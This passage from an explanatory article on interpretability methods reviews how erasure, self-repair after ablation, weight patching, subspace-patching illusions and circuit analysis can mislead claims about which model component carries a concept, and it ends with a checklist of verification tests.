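measures how much of $q$ the layer adds or removes. If $\lambda$ is −1, the layer removes it completely, and if $\lambda$ is 0.5, the layer enlarges it by half. Patrawala and colleagues split the previous layer's write along 4,096 perpendicular directions and examined the 50 in which it was strongest. In pairs of layers with a correction, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5. In pairs without one, they clustered around 0.

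These 50 directions covered only a little over 15% of the write's variance, so they describe only part of what happens to it. A $\lambda$ of −1 also doesn't show that the information is gone, because the layer could remove it from one direction and write it again in a perpendicular one, which $\lambda$ would not measure. A probe trained on the old direction would then fail even though the concept was still in the stream.

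Patrawala and colleagues prefer the explanation that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer deletes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might delete the wrong ones. They say they did not test this. Their measurements would look much the same if layers wrote too much and the next layer trimmed it, or if layers moved information to new directions. Decoding the deleted part could help distinguish these explanations, because under theirs it should contain plausible but wrong alternatives.

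A concept's strength depends on where one measures it. If layer 10 adds 5 units along a concept direction and layer 11 removes 2, a probe reads 5 after layer 10 and 3 after layer 11. A feature dictionary trained on layer 10's output finds the feature but can't show that layer 11 removes part of it.

### Credit for a write that no longer exists

Direct attribution multiplies each original write by the readout, whether or not the write is still in the stream at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose credit is misleading for this reason. They used a four-layer model with 512 dimensions and tracked how much of each component's write $b$ remained in the stream $x$:

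$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the component's output is fully present in the residual stream, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads together cancelled about 90.7% of the first-layer head's output.

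To confirm that the six heads were responding to this write, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input to the heads' value matrices and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91.

The researchers then wrote four prompts for which direct attribution gives the first-layer head credit for the right token. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to direct attribution, the head raised the score of "bottom" relative to "top". But the credit hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head can't have been using anything about the cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the credit given to four other high-credit heads.

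This last test shows that the credit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it would be misleading even if no later head erased the write. Subtracting the head's average contribution on unrelated texts would correct for that. Erasure causes a separate problem, because the credit for the original write should be counted together with the negative credit for the erasing heads. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two logits, which a researcher who looked only at the largest positive contributions would miss.

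Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts that have different correct answers and also using activation patching, which accounts for the effects of later components. They studied only one head in one small model, so their result shows that erasure can mislead direct attribution but not how often this happens.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Ablation has the opposite weakness. A component can make a large contribution in a normal run and still seem unimportant when a researcher removes it, because later components change what they write. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

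$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation works for a concept if one replaces the logit with a probe's score.

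When one layer is removed, later layers can make up for much of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less when the attention layer that raised it was missing. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

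This model copes with missing components even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout may teach models to do this, as earlier researchers had suspected, but it can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that work without them.

"Repair" suggests a backup that takes over, but the formula gives the same result when there is no backup at all. In a simplified version of two cases that McGrath and colleagues describe, a first component contributes 1 to the logit:

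| How a later component behaves | Normal run | First component ablated | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| It erases whatever the first one wrote | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| It supplies the contribution if the first one doesn't | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

Ablation changes nothing in either case. In the first, the component had no net effect, and in the second, the model has two ways to produce the same contribution. Telling them apart requires looking at the later component in the normal run. The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found would also count as self-repair, because a layer that normally removes part of a write stops doing so when the write is missing.

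Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using several model families and up to a million tokens per model. They replaced each head's output with its output on other text and looked at the 2% of tokens to which the head normally contributed most. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the change, an effect called self-repair. This compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

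Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation and not from any component. Let $S$ be the number that divides the stream in the normal run and $S'$ the number after the ablation. If no later component reacts, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and ablating the head shortens the stream by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although every other write is unchanged. This kind of repair restores none of the lost information and can't change which token ranks first.

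The measured effect of removing a component also depends on the type of ablation. Setting the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero reduced the residual stream's norm on all the tokens examined, while replacing it with output from other text did so on 91%. Setting another last-layer head's output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it.

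Ablation is still useful despite self-repair because the repair is usually partial. A researcher can ablate a component while holding all later components at their normal values, which shows its direct contribution, and then repeat the ablation with the later components free to respond. The difference between the two results is the effect of that response. Ablating a component together with its suspected backups shows whether the model needs the group. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs to the component that acts in the normal run or to those that take over when it is ablated. Both answers can be right, since the first concerns what happened in a particular run and the second concerns what the model could do without the component.

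### Separating the source from the carrier

A component can pass all of these tests and still only relay information that another component produced, as the attention head in layer 18 does in the Colosseum example. Activation patching can't reveal this, because the head's output contains "Rome" regardless of where the head got it.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move weights instead of activations. They use two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, run the base model on an unchanged prompt, and check whether the behaviour appears.

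Suppose that further training taught a feed-forward unit to respond to "answer in capital letters", and that a head which was the same before and after this training carries the unit's signal to the end of the prompt. Copying either component's activation from the trained model restores the signal at the end. Copying weights separates the two:

| Copied from the trained model | Feed-forward unit (source) | Head (carrier) |
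|---|---|---|
| Activation | Restores the signal | Restores the signal |
| Weights | Restores the signal | Has no effect |

The head's new weights have no effect because they are the same as the old ones and the base model provides no information for the head to move.

To measure the signal, Sun and colleagues built a direction $v$ from the average difference between the trained model's residual streams with and without the instruction. Let $F$ be the similarity between $v$ and a model's stream at a chosen layer and position. A component's score is the average over prompts of

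$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

The experiments covered six kinds of instruction, including writing in capitals and avoiding commas, and used three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. In detailed tests of the capitals instruction on the 3-billion-parameter pair, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified feed-forward units in early layers. Ablating a few of the selected heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone brought back little of it. Restoring the early feed-forward units brought back much more.

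They also traced which units supply the top 20 heads. On average over the six instructions, the units traced from one head overlapped by about 0.35 with those weight patching had picked, and for the best-matching head the overlap was 0.54. This supports the idea that the early units feed the heads, but the two rankings aren't independent, because both favour units whose weights changed a lot in training.

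Exact weight patching of single units took about 25 hours for the smallest model pair and 20 days for the largest on three graphics cards, so the researchers mostly screened units with a gradient-based estimate that takes seconds. About 80% of the top units matched between the two methods in the smallest model, but only 49% did in the largest.

The method can locate only what differs between the two models. If both models already store the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, copying weights between them cannot show where. Sun and colleagues therefore call the components they find "candidate" sources, relative to the pair of models. They also copy only each head's query and output weights, because heads in many models share their keys and values. If training changed what a head extracts through its value matrix, the method would miss that change and could understate the head's role as a source.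 Testing one component at a time can also miss sources, since several early units may have to work together before the signal appears.

### When a patch creates its own pathway

Researchers often want to locate a concept more precisely than a whole component, so they patch a single direction within it. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the vectors from two prompts and $v$ for a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

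$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\, v$$

Even if this changes the model's answer from the one for B to the one for A, $v$ may not carry the concept, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The direction $v$ may combine a direction they call disconnected, which differs between the prompts but has no effect downstream, with one they call dormant, which could change the answer but is equally inactive on both prompts.

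Suppose the disconnected coordinate is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the dormant coordinate is 0 on both. Let $v$ point halfway between the two directions. Patching along $v$ adds 1 to each coordinate:

| Vector | Disconnected coordinate | Dormant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 |
| B after patching along $v$ | 0 | 1 |
| B after replacing the whole vector | 1 | 0 |

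The patch changes the answer by activating the dormant coordinate, which neither prompt activates. Replacing the whole vector does not change the answer, because only the disconnected coordinate changes.

Feed-forward units are a likely place for this, because many directions in their activations don't affect the layer's output. Researchers also often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the intended answer. This search can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues report examples in GPT-2 models, both for sentences like the one about John and Mary and for factual recall. An edit to a layer's weights can work the same way, which may be one reason edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect.

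They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. A plausible reason is that many later components read the stream, so fewer of its directions are disconnected.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that vectors normally vary along some directions that don't affect later components, and that a method that finds these directions isn't producing an illusion. They also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. The test keeps only the part of $v$ that can affect the next matrix's output, patches along that part, and checks whether the effect remains.

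Their example is a tiny network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output gets $x$ from the third hidden value, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ should pass the test. They patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The table adds the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and a version of the test in which the readable part has length 1.

| Direction | Output after patching along it | Output with the readable part only | Output with the readable part rescaled to length 1 |
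|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the good direction keeps only 20% of its effect, as Wu and colleagues say. The arithmetic shows that with rescaling, which they say the original code does, it keeps its full effect. But the misleading direction also keeps its full effect, so neither version of the test can tell the two apart in this network. This supports their broader doubt about the test, but not their claim that rescaling would make the result worse. The network has a single output, so every readable part points the same way, and a real layer with hundreds of outputs could behave differently.

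Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments is stronger. In the John and Mary task, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that records which name came first. Patching the directions they found in feed-forward activations produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task more than 90% of the time. The evidence for an illusion came mainly from a measure based on changes in logits. If a patch moves the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, that measure shows a change of about 50%, even though the model's answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts because Makelov and colleagues learned and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

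In their own search, they looked for the same information about name order at the last token in GPT-2. At layer 8 (counting from zero), patching the stream entering the layer produced the intended answer in about 11% of cases. Patching the attention output produced it in 48%, the feed-forward output in 0%, and the stream leaving the layer in 69%. Attention in this layer therefore supplies much of the information.

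No single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. A head that scores 0% may still contribute. For example, if changing the answer takes 3 units and each head supplies 1, each head scores 0% alone, but three together score 100%. A measure based on logits would detect the separate contributions, so each side's preferred measure makes up for a weakness in the other's.

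The two sides aren't entirely opposed. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the original title.

### The components change with the example and the method

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. If a concept belonged to particular components, those components should appear in the circuits for different examples of a task but not in the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

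For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that made the cut in at least half of the examples. They then measured two things:

- Reuse is the share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over examples.
- The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's circuit.

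They did this with two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two levels of detail.

| Components | Method | Reuse (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole feed-forward layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole feed-forward layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single feed-forward units | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single feed-forward units | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

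Circuits of heads and layers were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of single units were specific to a task but changed from example to example. The sparse autoencoder features that Li and Subramani tested on Gemma 2 2B behaved much like single units.

The low specificity is partly due to the size of the components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward layers, so the top 10% is about 23 components. With EAP-IG, feed-forward layers made up over 90% of the circuits in both Gemma models, so ablating a circuit removed most of the model's feed-forward layers. A model damaged this badly would probably fail every task, and the gap would be close to zero however specialised the individual components were.

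Components shared by several tasks may also do something that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 feed-forward layers and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token. The circuits were generally not specific to their tasks, and addition was the main exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by about 25% on the other tasks.

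The choice of method affected which components a circuit included at least as much as the choice of task did. The two methods' head-and-layer circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Finding a component in a circuit is therefore weak evidence about its role unless a second method also finds it there.

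### Checks for a claim about one component

Suppose a researcher claims that feed-forward layer 6 supplies "Rome" at the word "Colosseum". The following checks could expose the most likely mistakes:

1. **Compare different answers.** The layer's write should favour "Rome" for the Colosseum and "Athens" for the Parthenon. If it favours "Rome" in both cases, it is a constant offset.
2. **Check that the write survives.** The researcher should measure how much of it remains in the stream at layer 18, where the head reads it. If an intermediate layer has removed it, the head must get "Rome" from somewhere else.
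3. **Ablate it in more than one way.** Replacing the write with one from another prompt avoids some of the side effects of setting it to zero. The researcher should do this once with later components free to respond and once with them held at their normal values.
4. **Restore it as well as removing it.** Inserting the write into a run on the Parthenon prompt should raise the probability of "Rome". If ablation hurts but insertion does nothing, the answer needs other components too.
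5. **Look for an earlier source.** Layer 6 might only translate something that layer 4 wrote. Ablating the earlier writes at "Colosseum" one at a time and recording layer 6's output again would show which of them it depends on. Some dependence is inevitable, because the layer has to recognise the name. The claim is in trouble if "Rome" is already decodable before layer 6, on landmarks that the probe has never seen.
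6. **Patch the whole output as well as any single direction.** If only the single direction works, the patch may have switched on a dormant pathway. The direction should also work on landmarks that the researcher did not use to find it.
7. **Ablate comparable components and test unrelated tasks.** Removing another early feed-forward layer should do less damage to the answer, and removing layer 6 should not do equal damage to addition.

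Even if a component passes all seven tests, other components may also contribute to the concept. To claim that layer 6 is the only source of "Rome", the researcher would also have to show that the other components can't produce it without layer 6, and testing layer 6 alone can't establish that.
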